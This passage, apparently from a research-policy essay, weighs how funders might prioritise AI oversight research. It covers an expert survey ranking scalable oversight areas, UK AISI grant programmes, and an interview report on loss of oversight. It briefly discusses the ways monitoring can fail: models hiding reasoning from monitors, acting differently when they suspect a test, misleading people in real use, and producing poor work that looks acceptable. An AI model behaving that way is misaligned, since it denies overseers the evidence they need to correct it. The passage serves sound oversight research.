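| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| Splitting up tasks so that weaker AIs can teach stronger ones | 47 | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 |
| Rewarding simple subtasks and building up to harder ones | 63 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 10.07 |
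| Training on feedback from an AI | 69 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |

The ranking is weaker support for working on practical tools first than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their definition of tractability disadvantages research that is unlikely to produce results within two years. The five-year project on strategic advice would score badly on tractability, even though it had to start before the work on code review. Debate also trails monitoring more on tractability than on importance. If the experts had rated debate as tractable as monitoring, its promise score would have been 17.3 and it would have ranked 15th.

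The scores are also rough. Only about one in ten invited researchers took part, and most areas in the table received eight to ten ratings. The top-ranked area, predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, received only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. The experts chose to rate areas they knew, so some may have been rating their own work. The survey also predates most of the evidence about queues in code review.

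O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to support, among other things, "scalable oversight tools" within two years for less than $10 million. This is a little surprising, since every area in their survey's scalable oversight category ranked 32nd or lower. The advice may refer mainly to monitoring agents, which the survey put in a different category. None of the survey's areas corresponds to coding, science or strategic advice, so the results can't show how experts would rank those three.

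Funders' programmes don't rank the three either. The largest recent public call was a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund is closed to applications, and AISI thought it unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so companies do pay for some external research.

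The fund organises its aims by what an AI might do wrong. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says projects should either prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions they may attempt, or design systems that don't attempt them. The agenda includes many questions about debate and scalable oversight, but UK AISI warns readers not to treat the level of detail as a sign of importance, because it largely reflects what its teams and collaborators have worked on.

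UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* comes closer to naming the three limits. It describes scalable oversight as assessing AI on tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. This description includes the shortages of time and expertise but not the shortage of feedback, and it doesn't specify which comes first. One sentence in an agenda is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that feedback gets less attention.

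At least one funder gives priority to work that would not happen without its support. DSIT (2025), the UK government's technology department, announced that the institute would apply this rule to its grants for practical security solutions. Under this rule, a less polished project that no firm wants should be funded ahead of a faster code reviewer that a software firm would build anyway.

AI security faces a similar choice. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* rates shared resources, assessment protocols and ways of responding to incidents as the most cost-effective priorities. The most important ones tend to need large institutions or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. A funder who looks only for the best return on the next grant could therefore keep choosing the most cost-effective priorities and never begin the most important ones.

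### Disagreements about facts and about values

Funders may disagree because they have different expectations about AI or different values. More evidence helps mainly when their expectations differ. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. These interviews give some idea of how much of the disagreement is factual.

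The report is about whether people can audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents, which is a more modest kind of oversight than most of the research above addresses. Taylor notes that scalable oversight has a higher standard, since its techniques would have to become robust enough to train superhuman systems. The interviews therefore don't show which limit the interviewees think comes first.

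UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* gives four examples of disagreements among the experts. Each is mainly about facts, but acting on the answer usually takes a judgement about values as well:

| Disagreement | What evidence could settle | What would remain a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Will models stop reasoning in text that people can read? | Whether other designs work better, and how much harder they are to monitor | How much performance to give up for readable reasoning |
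| Will it be enough to watch an AI's actions and block suspicious ones? | How many harmful actions get through | How much harm is acceptable |
| Do staged temptations reveal how a model would really behave? | Whether models act differently when they suspect a test | How strong the evidence must be before release |
| Will a model trained to be honest and open stay that way in real use? | How often it misleads people outside training | How much dishonesty to tolerate |

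The first disagreement matters a great deal for monitoring. Many models now write out their reasoning step by step, and people or other AI systems can check it for signs of cheating. A model that reasoned entirely in its internal state would remove that source of evidence. Redwood Research (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report, with outside verification, how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. These reports would show how large the trade-off is between performance and the ability to monitor models, though people would still have to decide how to weigh the two.

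The fourth disagreement bears most directly on strategic advice, because a board needs honesty where it can't check the advice. Taylor reports that most methods of training for honesty are at an early stage, though many of the experts thought these methods could become central to oversight with enough effort. Such research may need a head start of several years.

Ranking research also requires a value judgment about which harms to count. O'Brien and colleagues asked only about very large harms. An expert who believed that better code review would save thousands of companies from costly mistakes could still rate its importance low, because those mistakes would never amount to a disaster. A funder who wanted to reduce total losses might put code review first, while one who cared mainly about irreversible disasters might choose oversight of alignment research, even if both agreed on every date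 and probability.

The interview report also supports some work on today's problems that needs little new research. Taylor and colleagues found that developers could probably have prevented some past failures with techniques that already existed. Taylor personally thinks people can usually catch current AI systems deliberately doing something bad, except possibly when they produce "slop", or poor work that looks acceptable. Slop accounts for much of what worries code reviewers and boards.

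The experts and the literature also suggest that current oversight is likely to get worse unless somebody acts. Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways this could happen, and UK AISI warns that some of the decline could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on. The report recommends that developers measure these properties, publish the results and forecast how they will change. Funders with different priorities could all use such forecasts, because the accuracy of a latest start date depends on how well they can estimate when the limit will bind.
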